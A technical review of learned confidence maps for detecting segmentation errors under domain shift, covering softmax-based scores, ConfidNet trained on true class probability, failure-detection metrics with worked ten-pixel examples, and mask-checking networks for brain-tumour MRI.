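# Learned confidence maps for detecting segmentation errors under domain shift

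## What is a confidence map, and how is its ability to find errors measured?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every voxel of a 3D scan. The classes might be road, car and pedestrian in a street scene, or tumour, kidney and heart chamber in medical scans. Neural networks do this well on many datasets, but they mislabel some pixels, and the segmentation alone doesn't show which ones. A confidence map gives every pixel a score that should be high where the segmentation is right and low where it is wrong, so that a system can pass low-scoring regions to a person or another sensor.

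Some confidence maps come directly from the probabilities that the segmentation network computes. Others come from a confidence network, a second network trained on labelled images to predict where the first tends to make errors. Either kind is useful only if the low scores fall on the errors. This is hardest on images unlike the training images, such as a street in fog or a scan from a scanner not used in training.

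### Confidence from the segmentation network's own output

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, treat segmentation as classification repeated at every pixel. For each pixel the network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

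The network labels each pixel with the class that has the highest probability. If a human annotator has also labelled the image, comparing the two labels pixel by pixel gives the error map, which records where the network went wrong. An image from Cityscapes, a widely used set of photographs of European streets, has about two million pixels, each of which gives a right-or-wrong outcome. When the network is in use, there are no human labels from which to make an error map, so the confidence map is used to estimate where the errors are.

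Two confidence scores can be computed from the softmax output alone. Maximum class probability (MCP) is the probability of the most likely class. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely, so low entropy counts as high confidence.

MCP can be high on wrong pixels because it is the largest of the probabilities, so on a wrong pixel it is the probability the network gives to the wrong class. The exponential in the softmax also turns small leads in the logits into high probabilities. With two classes, a logit lead of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured the effect on classifiers of whole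 images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the images that their network got wrong had a mean MCP of 80%. Random noise fed into a classifier of handwritten digits produced a mean MCP of 91%.

Entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability, so a correct and an incorrect prediction can have the same entropy. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two predictions over three classes, [0.65, 0.34, 0.01] and [0.34, 0.65, 0.01], where the first class is the correct one. The first prediction is right and the second is wrong, but they have the same entropy and the same MCP. The probability of the correct class, or true class probability (TCP), is 0.65 for the first and 0.34 for the second, so it would distinguish them, but computing it requires the label.

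### Domain shift, and the difference between strange and wrong

The networks train on labeled images from a source domain and are then used on unlabeled images from a target domain. Any difference between the two domains is a domain shift. In one common test, the source is frames from the video game GTA5 and the target is Cityscapes, so the shift is from synthetic to real images.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes covariate shifts from new-class shifts. In a covariate shift, the known classes look different but their correct labels stay the same, as when snow covers a road. The network may or may not label each pixel of the road correctly, so the confidence map has to tell the correct pixels from the wrong ones. In a new-class shift, the image contains things for which the network has no label, such as an auto-rickshaw.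 The network mislabels every pixel of the auto-rickshaw, so the map should give them all low confidence.

Tests often cover only changed appearance or only new kinds of object. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained on Cityscapes on two other datasets: IDD, which has scenes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and ACDC, which has fog, rain, snow and night. The main experiments scored only the 19 Cityscapes classes. The results therefore cover changed appearance but not new objects such as rickshaws, which are in IDD but not in Cityscapes.

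Failure detection is also confused with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An OOD detector should flag inputs unlike the training data, while a failure detector should flag wrong predictions. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a segmentation network that moves to a new hospital. Every scan there is technically OOD, but perhaps only a few are segmented badly, and scans from the original hospital can fail too. A detector that rejected every scan from the new hospital and none from the old would score perfectly on OOD detection while discarding good segmentations and accepting bad ones.

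Jaeger and colleagues add that the "outlier" label behind such a score is subjective under covariate shift, because there is no clear amount of fog at which a street scene becomes an outlier. Whether a prediction was wrong can be checked wherever labels exist. The experiments of de Jorge and colleagues also suggest that a network can be good at detecting shifted images without being equally good at detecting errors. They used the average MCP of each image to separate Cityscapes from the shifted sets. A small ResNet-18, an older type of network, separated them best, although newer types segmented the shifted images markedly better. A likely explanation is that networks that segment foggy images well also stay more confident on them, which is not a defect when the goal is to find errors.

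### Ranking and calibration

A confidence map can be good in two separate ways. It ranks well if wrong pixels score lower than correct ones. It is calibrated if its scores match how often pixels are correct, so that 80% of the pixels with a score of 0.8 are correct.

Good ranking doesn't imply good calibration, or the reverse. If every score in a perfectly ranked map is divided by ten, the order stays the same, but pixels that are almost certainly right now score below 0.1. If a network labels 80% of pixels correctly and every pixel gets the score 0.8, the map is perfectly calibrated on average but useless for finding errors, because right and wrong pixels score the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel's result on CIFAR-10 is a milder, real example of good ranking with poor calibration. The mean MCP on errors was 80%, which is badly misleading as a probability, yet a correctly classified image had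 a higher MCP than a misclassified one in about 93% of pairs.

Learned confidence can also rank predictions better while being less well calibrated. Corbière's thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), compares MCP with ConfidNet, an early confidence network. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ConfidNet put 93.15% of pairs in the right order, against 92.93% for MCP, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. Its calibration error was 1.11%, against 0.50% for MCP. On the harder CIFAR-100, ConfidNet improved both ranking and calibration. However, temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one constant, reduced MCP's calibration error to 5.16%, against 15.61% for ConfidNet.

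The thesis also states that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of scores unchanged. This is always true with two classes, but it can fail with three or more. For example, a pixel with logits (10, 9, 0) has a lower MCP than one with logits (2, 0, 0), 0.73 against 0.79, but dividing the logits by 2 reverses the order, to 0.62 against 0.58. Corrections that vary across the image can change the ranking in more ways. De Jorge and colleagues found that a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each pixel also improved the ranking of errors under strong shift.

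A good ranking is enough to pick out the worst tenth of the pixels for inspection. Combining the score with other probabilities, or promising that accepted pixels are 95% correct, also requires calibration, meaning that the scores match the actual proportion of correct pixels. Calibration degrades sharply under domain shift. Between Cityscapes and ACDC, de Jorge and colleagues saw segmentation error grow two- to threefold and calibration error about fortyfold, both relative to the best network on Cityscapes. *DA-Cal* (2026) describes cross-domain calibration in segmentation as still unresolved, and *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that averaging several networks improved segmentation on artificially altered Cityscapes images but did not reliably fix calibration.

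### The metrics, on ten pixels

Suppose an image has ten pixels, ranked from highest to lowest confidence, and the predicted labels at ranks 3, 7 and 10 are wrong. Coverage is the share of pixels that a user accepts, starting from the highest confidence, and risk is the share of accepted pixels that are wrong.

| Rank | Confidence | Label | Coverage down to here | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 |
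| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 40% | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.94 | right | 50% | 1/5 |
| 6 | 0.91 | right | 60% | 1/6 |
| 7 | 0.88 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 |
| 8 | 0.82 | right | 80% | 2/8 |
| 9 | 0.74 | right | 90% | 2/9 |
| 10 | 0.62 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 |

**Risk and coverage.** Accepting every pixel gives a risk of 30%. Accepting 70% of them gives 2/7, or about 29%, so rejecting three pixels barely lowers the risk. At 50% coverage the risk is 1/5, so if a user has the rejected half checked by hand, one in five of the accepted pixels will still be wrong. Risk can also rise as coverage falls. It does so here between 80% and 70% coverage, because the pixel rejected at that step was correct. *FSNet* (2021), which presents a failure detector for segmentation networks, reports that 10.5% of the accepted pixels were wrong at 60% coverage on Cityscapes.

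The **area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC)** is the average risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. The ten risks in the table average 0.20. A random order would give 0.30 on average, which is the overall error rate, and an ideal order, with all three errors at the bottom, would give 0.065. The excess AURC is the difference between the measured and ideal values, here 0.136. *ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing uncertainty estimates in segmentation, connects the points of the curve with straight lines before computing the area, which changes the AURC slightly (to 0.186 here) but leaves the excess unchanged. AURC is useful when the user has not yet decided how much to reject, but it can hide a poor result at the coverage level an application needs.

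**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right and three wrong pixels make 21 pairs. The error at rank 3 has two right pixels above it, the error at rank 7 has five, and the error at rank 10 has all seven, so AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67. A random ordering would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering would score 1. AUROC depends only on the ordering, and it would not change if errors were a hundred times rarer.

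**False-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate.** Here a right pixel counts as a positive. The user sets the threshold just low enough to keep at least 95% of the right pixels, then measures the share of wrong pixels that also pass. With seven right pixels, keeping 95% means keeping all seven, so the threshold falls below rank 9 and two of the three errors pass, a rate of 67%. This measure suits users who can tolerate few false alarms, and the results are often poor. In Corbière's thesis, MCP reached an AUROC of 84% on the street scenes of CamVid, but 64% of the wrong pixels passed at this threshold.

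**Average precision**, also called AUPR-Error, treats errors as the positives and is calculated from the bottom of the list, starting with the least confident pixel. The first pixel is an error (precision 1/1), the second error is at the fourth pixel (2/4) and the third is at the eighth (3/8), which gives a mean of 0.63. An inspector who checks pixels in this order can read a higher value as less time spent on correct pixels.

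**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the only one of these metrics that depends on the scores' values and not just their order. It sorts pixels into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct pixels in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pixels. Suppose there are two bins of five pixels each. The upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.966 and 80% of its pixels are correct, while the lower bin has a mean confidence of 0.794 and 60% are correct. The gaps are 0.166 and 0.194, so ECE is 0.18. The scores therefore overstate reliability by about 18 percentage points. Subtracting 0.18 from every score would reduce ECE to 0.014 and leave the other metrics unchanged.

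### When the error rate changes

Domain shift usually raises the error rate, and several of these metrics change with the error rate even when the ranking is no better or worse. Average precision is the most misleading. For a random ranking it roughly equals the share of errors, so if that share rises from 5% to 20%, the score of a worthless map rises fourfold. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, average precision was 48% on handwritten digits and 62% on CIFAR-100, but random rankings would have scored 1.7% and 21%, so the higher score does not indicate a better ranking. AUROC was lower on CIFAR-100, at 87% compared with 97% on the digits.

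AURC, by contrast, gets worse as errors increase. Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) prefers AUROC because an ensemble of networks, being more accurate, can obtain a lower risk-coverage curve than a single network without being any better at spotting its own mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues, and later Zenk and colleagues, want accuracy to count because they are concerned with errors that reach the user unflagged, and preventing such an error is as good as catching it. They also point out that a method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect.

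The dispute mostly disappears when the segmentation network is fixed and only the confidence map varies. The errors and the ideal AURC are then the same for every map, so a lower AURC can come only from a better ordering. The objection still applies to comparisons between different networks or between source and target images, where a raw AURC depends on both the number of errors and their ordering. To avoid mixing the two, De Jorge and colleagues rescale the area so that a random ranking scores 0 and an ideal one 100%. On this scale, the ranking of the ten pixels scores about 42%.

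Even with a fixed network, the choice of metric can decide which map ranks higher. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored connected regions of a predicted class instead of single pixels, and counted a region as failed if it overlapped no true region of that class. On Cityscapes, one score had a higher AUROC than another (0.8420 against 0.8375) but also a higher failure rate among the 90% of regions it retained (24.709% against 24.464%). Both differences are tiny, and part of the reversal may come from the weighting, since the AUROC pooled all regions while the failure rate gave each image equal weight. A small lead in AUROC is therefore weak evidence about the risk at the coverage a user needs.

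## How does a separate network learn confidence from labelled source images?

Computing true class probability (TCP) requires labels, which source images have. A second network can therefore learn to estimate TCP from these labelled images and then estimate it for images without labels. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues presented in 2019 and extended in 2020, works this way. They tested it mostly on whole-image classifiers and also adapted it to segmentation.

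### What TCP guarantees

Two facts make TCP attractive as a target. If TCP is above 1/2, the prediction is right, because the other probabilities add up to less than 1/2 and none of them can be larger than TCP. If TCP is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction is wrong, because the K probabilities add up to 1 and the largest must therefore be at least 1/K.

Correctly and wrongly labelled pixels can both have a TCP between 1/K and 1/2. Suppose there are three classes, and a pixel whose true class is the first has probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The network labels it correctly, and its TCP is 0.40. A second pixel, whose true class is the second, has probabilities (0.52, 0.45, 0.03). The network labels it wrongly, but its TCP is 0.45, which ranks it above the correct pixel. MCP also ranks the error higher, by a wider margin (0.52 against 0.40).

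The size of this gap depends on K. With two classes, such as tumour and background, 1/K equals 1/2 and the gap disappears, apart from exact ties. With the 11 classes of CamVid, it runs from 0.09 to 0.5. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap on CIFAR-10 and suggest overconfidence as the reason. A network that puts nearly all its probability on one class has a TCP near 1 when right and near 0 when wrong. By the same reasoning, a network that spread its probability more evenly would have more pixels in the gap.

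Dividing TCP by MCP gives a ratio that is 1 for every correct pixel and below 1 for every wrong one. In the example, it is 1 for the first pixel and 0.87 for the second. But all correct pixels then have the same target, whether the segmentation network gave the right class a slightly higher probability than the next class or a much higher one, and this may make the ratio harder to learn.

### Why an estimate of TCP has no such guarantees

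Both guarantees hold for TCP itself. A confidence network has only the image to work from, and pixels that look alike to it can have different true classes. If it learns by minimising squared error, the best score it can give to a group of indistinguishable pixels is their average TCP:

best score = Σₖ qₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the segmentation network assigns to class k, and qₖ is the share of pixels with the same predicted probabilities whose true class is k. Suppose 60% of pixels with probabilities (0.52, 0.45, 0.03) belong to the first class and 40% to the second. The segmentation network labels them all as the first class, so 60% are right, with a TCP of 0.52, and 40% are wrong, with a TCP of 0.45. The best score is 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.45, or about 0.49, and both the right and the wrong pixels receive it.

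If the true shares qₖ matched the probabilities pₖ, the best score would be Σ pₖ², which can be computed from the softmax output without training anything. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* includes a score called DOCTOR that uses this sum. A confidence network can improve on it only by learning where the segmentation network's probabilities are misleading, for instance if that network mistakes shaded pavement for road more often than its probabilities imply.

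ConfidNet's estimates can differ widely from the true-class probability it is trained to predict. Corbière's thesis shows an image of a 3 from a house number that the classifier read as a 9 with a maximum class probability (MCP) of 0.93. The true class therefore had a probability of at most 0.07, but ConfidNet gave a score of 0.74. That score is lower than the MCP, which helps with ranking, but anyone who treated a score above 1/2 as proof of a correct prediction would still have accepted the error.

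### Training, step by step

1. **Train the segmentation network and freeze it.** This is ordinary training on labelled source images with the cross-entropy loss, which for each pixel is −log(TCP). TCP is therefore e raised to minus the loss, and a network that estimates TCP is in effect estimating the segmentation network's loss. After this step the weights no longer change, so the errors stay the same too.

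2. **Compute the targets.** The frozen network processes the labelled images, and its probability for the annotated class at each pixel gives a TCP map for each image.

3. **Attach a confidence head.** A segmentation network has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and final layers that turn features into class probabilities. ConfidNet is a stack of five layers that takes its input from the penultimate layer of the frozen network. Its last operation, a sigmoid, squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1.

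4. **Train the head alone.** For N pixels with scores cᵢ, training minimises the mean squared error (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − TCPᵢ)². A score of 0.95 on a pixel with a TCP of 0.05 adds 0.81 to the sum, while a score of 0.90 on a pixel with a TCP of 0.95 adds only 0.0025. Confident scores on errors therefore cost far more than small inaccuracies on correct pixels. In Corbière's thesis, this stage lasts 100 passes through the data, and the version with the best average precision on validation images is kept for the next stage.

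5. **Optionally, fine-tune a copy of the encoder.** The features from step 1 served to tell classes apart, and they may not be ideal for telling errors from correct predictions. The head and a copy of the encoder can therefore continue training together, while the original encoder still produces the segmentation. This stage is short and uses a learning rate 100 to 1,000 times lower than before. It also switches off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because the randomness could pull the copy too far from the original. Fine-tuning with dropout left on brought no improvement.

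The head adds little computation at inference if it shares the frozen encoder. Giving it a fine-tuned copy of the encoder instead roughly doubles the total, because two encoders process every image.

### From one score to a map

An image classifier produces one list of features per image, which ConfidNet passes through dense layers, where each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A segmentation network produces a list of features for every location, so the segmentation version of ConfidNet replaces the dense layers with 1×1 convolutions, which apply the same weighted sums at each location and produce a score for each one.

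A 1×1 convolution doesn't combine neighbouring locations, so the head can use a pixel's surroundings only to the extent that the encoder has already captured them in that pixel's features. This can be a weakness in street scenes, where objects range from a distant pedestrian covering a few pixels to a nearby bus covering thousands.

The 2020 extension by Corbière and colleagues adds a multi-scale head. It applies several 3×3 atrous convolutions in parallel, each taking its nine inputs from locations spaced apart. With a spacing of 6, for example, nine weights cover a window 13 locations wide. Each branch continues through four ordinary convolutional layers. The head then adds the branches, enlarges the result to the size of the image and applies the sigmoid. The extension belongs to ConDA, a method for adapting confidence to unlabelled target images. The ablation of the multi-scale head measured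 how well a retrained segmentation network performed, not how well the head ranked errors. Memory limits ruled out fine-tuning the encoder in that setting.

### Results on images like the training images

Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with MCP, Monte Carlo dropout and Trust Score. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training, runs the network many times (100 in the thesis) and computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Trust Score uses the network's features to measure the distance from the test example to the nearest training example of the predicted class and to the nearest one of any other class. A high ratio of the second distance to the first counts as high confidence.

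The table gives average precision on errors, in percent, for image classification in the five-run experiments of Corbière and colleagues. They used both a simple perceptron and a small convolutional network to classify MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Image classification | MCP | MC dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 47.25 | 40.98 | 52.13 | 59.72 |
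| MNIST, convolutional | 36.08 | 42.12 | 33.47 | 45.45 |
| SVHN | 46.20 | 45.15 | 44.77 | 48.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.37 | 48.08 | 41.80 | 53.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.30 | 71.88 | 66.77 | 73.55 |

ConfidNet had the highest average precision in every row. On CIFAR-10 it led MCP by 5.35 points, and the standard deviation between runs was under 0.7 for both methods. Its gains on other metrics were smaller. AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.18% to 92.05%, and at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, the share of errors that passed fell from 49% to 45%. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout had the better (lower) AURC, 0.101 against ConfidNet's 0.108.

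Corbière and colleagues obtained the segmentation results on CamVid using SegNet, a convolutional network. The training and test images came from the same dataset, so these are source-domain results. All values are percentages.

| CamVid segmentation | Errors passing at 95% of correct pixels kept | Average precision, errors | Average precision, correct pixels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 63.87 | 48.53 | 96.37 | 84.42 |
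| MC dropout | 62.95 | 49.35 | 96.40 | 84.58 |
| Trust Score | – | 20.42 | 92.72 | 68.33 |
| ConfidNet | 61.52 | 50.51 | 96.58 | 85.02 |

The ranking of methods is the same on all four metrics, but the gains are small. ConfidNet improves average precision on errors by about 2 points over MCP. Corbière's thesis reports a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for both values, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. With ConfidNet, about 615 of every 1,000 wrong pixels still pass the threshold, compared with about 639 with MCP. On the street scene the researchers chose as an illustration, average precision was 55.53% for ConfidNet and 54.69% for MCP.

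Trust Score's poor result is hard to interpret because the researchers used only a small random sample of the training and test pixels. They did this because the method searches for the nearest neighbour among all labelled training pixels, which takes a great deal of computation. ConfidNet doesn't need this search, and it needs only one pass per image, unlike Monte Carlo dropout, which needs many.

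On CamVid, ConfidNet also had a lower expected calibration error than MCP (7.57% versus 9.65%), but temperature scaling reduced MCP's error to 4.77%.

A fine-tuned ConfidNet uses about as much computation as two networks, so a fair baseline is an ensemble that averages two ordinary classifiers. Corbière's thesis compares the two methods, but only for image classification. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet reached an average precision of 54.00% and the ensemble 48.81%, while their AUROC values were nearly equal, at 92.39% and 92.26%. Neither metric accounts for the ensemble's usually higher accuracy.

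### Which parts of the method matter

The obvious target for an error detector is binary, with 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Corbière and colleagues tried this with binary cross-entropy and with focal loss, a variant that gives more weight to hard examples. They also tried a ranking loss, which penalises errors that score above correct predictions in the same training batch. The table combines results from the 2019 paper and the 2020 extension, again as average precision on errors. The values for SVHN and CIFAR-10, both image classification datasets, come from the 2019 experiments, so they differ from the five-run averages above.

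| Training target and loss | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CamVid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, squared error | 50.72 | 49.94 | 50.51 |
| TCP divided by MCP, squared error | – | 48.78 | 51.35 |
| Right or wrong, binary cross-entropy | 50.00 | 47.95 | 48.96 |
| Right or wrong, focal loss | 49.96 | 47.76 | – |
| Right above wrong, ranking loss | 48.11 | 44.04 | – |
| No second network (MCP) | 48.18 | 45.36 | 48.53 |

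On CamVid, a confidence network with binary targets was only 0.43 points better than MCP and slightly worse than Monte Carlo dropout. Most of ConfidNet's advantage there came from its choice of target rather than from the second network. Although the ranking loss addresses the ranking of errors most directly, it did worse than MCP on both classification sets.

The researchers argue that TCP carries more information than a binary label. Two correct pixels with TCPs of 0.55 and 0.99 have the same binary label, but the first was close to being an error. The network can learn what errors look like from such near misses, even if there are few actual errors. The ratio of TCP to MCP discards this information for correct pixels, and did worse than TCP on CIFAR-10 but better on CamVid. The researchers attribute the difference to the amount of data, since each CamVid pixel is a training example.

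Fine-tuning helped more on some datasets than on others. On CIFAR-100, average precision before fine-tuning was 71.30%, the same as MCP's in the five-run table, so the whole gain over MCP came from fine-tuning the copied encoder. On CIFAR-10, the head alone reached 50.18%, and fine-tuning added 3.5 points. On CamVid, fine-tuning raised average precision only from 50.12% to 50.51% in Corbière's thesis, so someone with limited memory could skip the second encoder for segmentation and lose little, at least on that dataset. On SVHN, a head with three layers was enough to beat MCP, and adding more layers left performance about the same.

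### Too few errors to learn from

A confidence network needs examples of errors, but the segmentation network or classifier has already trained on the same images and gets most of them right. Corbière and colleagues list this shortage of errors as a limitation of their approach. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, the classifier was right on 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of validation images, so the confidence network saw a much smaller share of errors in training than in validation.

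The confidence network can instead be trained on labelled images that the classifier has never seen, since the classifier's errors on them should resemble its errors in use. When the researchers held out 10% of the training data for this, average precision fell in four of the five classification experiments. It fell from 59.72% to 38.22% for the MNIST perceptron, from 48.64% to 43.15% on SVHN, and by less than one point on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 0.27 points. The confidence network trained this way did worse than plain MCP on SVHN and with both the perceptron and the convolutional network on MNIST.

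The number of errors explains much of this pattern. A tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 6,000, and at an accuracy above 97%, these contain fewer than 180 errors. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. At the accuracies above, the 5,000 held-out images contain about 1,700 errors, and the other 45,000 contain about 2,000. The held-out errors are probably more typical of those the classifier makes on new images. A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

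This shortage of errors is less severe in segmentation. The CamVid images in the 2019 experiments had 360 × 480 pixels, so if 10% of the labels are wrong, one image contains over 17,000 wrong pixels. Training the confidence network on held-out images instead of the training set made almost no difference, with an average precision of 50.15% compared with 50.28%. However, many wrong pixels can come from a single mistake, such as labelling a whole wall as a building, so the training data may still contain few distinct kinds of error. Corbière and colleagues suggest creating more errors artificially, for example by strongly altering the training images, and later methods for unseen domains use this idea.

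### Independent tests on image classification

Jaeger and colleagues reimplemented ConfidNet and tested it on six image classification datasets. Three were not in the original experiments: iWildCam, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras; BREEDS, which has broad object categories; and CAMELYON, which has images of tissue samples. The table shows their AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, for test images from the same distribution as the training images. Lower values are better. Monte Carlo dropout here uses the highest averaged probability instead of the entropy.

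| Image classification | MCP | MC dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |

ConfidNet beat MCP on three datasets and lost on three. Its AURC was more than twice MCP's on iWildCam and half MCP's on CAMELYON, although the CAMELYON results varied so much that the researchers averaged ten runs instead of the usual five. ConfidNet still beat MCP on CIFAR-10, as originally reported, but Monte Carlo dropout beat ConfidNet there and on every other dataset except CAMELYON.

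This is consistent with the original measurements. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet has a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But averaging over many runs with dropout also makes the classifier more accurate, which counts towards AURC but not AUROC. The result also depends on which score is computed from the averaged probabilities. With entropy, as in the original comparison, Monte Carlo dropout had an AURC of 5.43 on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than ConfidNet.

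Rounding can also make a learned score look better than it is. In the standard 32-bit number format, the softmax rounds a probability to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17, so all such predictions tie under MCP. Jaeger and colleagues found that this hardly affected their convolutional networks. But for a vision transformer, a newer and more accurate kind of classifier, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC of MCP on CIFAR-10 from 85.85% to 94.90%. This gain is about ten times the one ConfidNet had shown over MCP on the same dataset, so researchers need to rule out rounding before they compare scores on a very accurate network.

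The mixed record isn't due only to the choice of AURC. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* used AUROC and the share of errors accepted when 80% of correct predictions are kept, neither of which rewards a more accurate classifier. It compared nine confidence scores, including ConfidNet, on six datasets of medical images such as chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat MCP. Both re-tests are weaker evidence about segmentation because they scored whole images. Each image supplies at most one error, whereas segmentation gives ConfidNet far more wrong pixels to train on.

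## What other evidence can an error predictor use besides the segmenter's own features?

ConfidNet computes its scores from the features of the segmentation network it checks, so it can't detect an error whose features match those of a correct prediction. Fine-tuning a copy of the encoder reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, since the copy starts from the same weights.

Some error predictors compare the finished mask directly with the image. Others generate a new image from the mask and look for differences from the real one, or classify each predicted object using its size, class and average uncertainty. All of them need masks with known errors to learn from, so researchers have either collected a segmenter's real mistakes or created faulty masks.

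### Checking a finished mask against the scan

Qiu, Chakrabarty and colleagues (*QCResUNet*, 2024; published in *Medical Image Analysis*, January 2026) trained a network that takes a medical scan and a finished mask and estimates how good the mask is and where it is wrong. The network doesn't need the segmenter's features or probabilities, so it can also check masks from software whose internals are inaccessible.

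The main task is to check masks of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Each patient has four kinds of MRI scan, called modalities: T1, T1 with a contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR. They show different tissues; for example, the contrast scan shows the actively enhancing part of the tumour best, and FLAIR shows the swelling around it. The masks mark three nested regions: the whole tumour, its core and the enhancing part.

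QCResUNet has three kinds of output. It predicts the Dice score of the mask and its surface Dice, which is the share of the predicted and true outlines that lie within a set distance of each other. It also produces an error map for each of the three regions. An encoder computes features from the scan and mask together, and its last layers lead to the two scores. A decoder branches off from the encoder's middle layers and enlarges their features to the size of the scan to make the maps. All parts train together on the loss

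L = |Dice error| + |surface Dice error| + λ (map overlap loss + map cross-entropy)

with λ set to 1. Training for both tasks helped both. Without the whole-scan scores, the overlap between predicted and true error maps fell from 0.769 to 0.746, measured as a Dice score. A network with the same type of encoder but no error maps predicted the Dice score slightly less well, with a correlation of 0.955 instead of 0.968.

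The scans came from BraTS 2021, a collection of 1,251 patients from 23 sites, 251 of whom were used only for testing. Good segmenters seldom produce very bad masks, so Qiu and colleagues made them on purpose. They trained two segmenters, the convolutional nnU-Net and the transformer nnFormer, seven times each, with a different set of modalities each time. Six of the seven sets left out at least two of the four modalities. They also saved masks throughout training, using a very low learning rate so that mask quality would rise slowly. Finally, they randomly rotated, shifted, scaled and warped the experts' masks.

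This gave 98,048 training masks, most of them still fairly good. To correct the imbalance, the researchers drew masks evenly from ten bands of Dice score between 0 and 1 for both training and testing.

The external tests used 40 patients from Sub-Saharan Africa (BraTS-SSA), whose scans have poorer contrast and resolution, and 175 patients from Washington University School of Medicine (WUSM). The first row of the table gives the whole-scan results for masks from nnU-Net and nnFormer.

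| Test scans | Dice: correlation | Dice: mean error | Surface Dice: correlation | Surface Dice: mean error | Error map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS 2021 (internal) | 0.968 | 0.064 | 0.958 | 0.056 | 0.769 |
| BraTS-SSA (external) | 0.964 | 0.060 | 0.954 | 0.057 | 0.702 |
| WUSM (external) | 0.912 | 0.087 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.684 |

On BraTS-SSA, the whole-scan scores were about as accurate as on the internal set, but the error maps were clearly worse, so accurate whole-scan scores do not guarantee that the map marks the right voxels. On WUSM, both got worse. The BraTS-SSA result comes from only 40 patients, with about 30 test masks each (1,204 in total).

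A baseline that relied on the segmenter's own uncertainty lost more accuracy on the new scans. It used Monte Carlo dropout to make an uncertainty map and a random forest to estimate Dice from it. The correlation between its estimates and the true Dice score fell from 0.784 on the internal scans to 0.617 on WUSM, and the overlap of its error maps fell from 0.360 to 0.283. A plain ResNet-50 regressor, which made no error maps, was almost as robust as QCResUNet, with correlations of 0.960 on the internal scans and 0.895 on WUSM. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from learning quality from many graded masks, and less from QCResUNet's particular design.

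### Why these scores may flatter the checker

The high correlations depend partly on the even spread of the test masks. Dice scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29. QCResUNet's typical error on the internal set, as a root mean square, works out at 0.08. If the errors don't depend on the true score, the expected correlation is

r = s / √(s² + 0.08²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true scores. For s = 0.29 this gives 0.96, close to the measured value. For a good segmenter whose Dice scores vary with a standard deviation of only 0.08, the same errors would give a correlation of 0.71.

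The spread affects the error maps too. Half of the test masks have a Dice score below 0.5, and their errors are large. Qiu and colleagues observed that the maps can be less accurate on good masks, where the errors are thin strips along the boundary. They consider these errors less important to correct. That is reasonable for screening out failed scans, but a surgeon or radiotherapist may care about exactly where the boundary lies.

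An error predictor can outdo the segmenter only if it has better information or better training. For a single region, such as the whole tumour, flipping every voxel that a perfect error map marks as wrong produces the correct mask, so predicting that map is as hard as segmenting the scan perfectly. With many classes it is somewhat easier, because the map doesn't have to give the right class.

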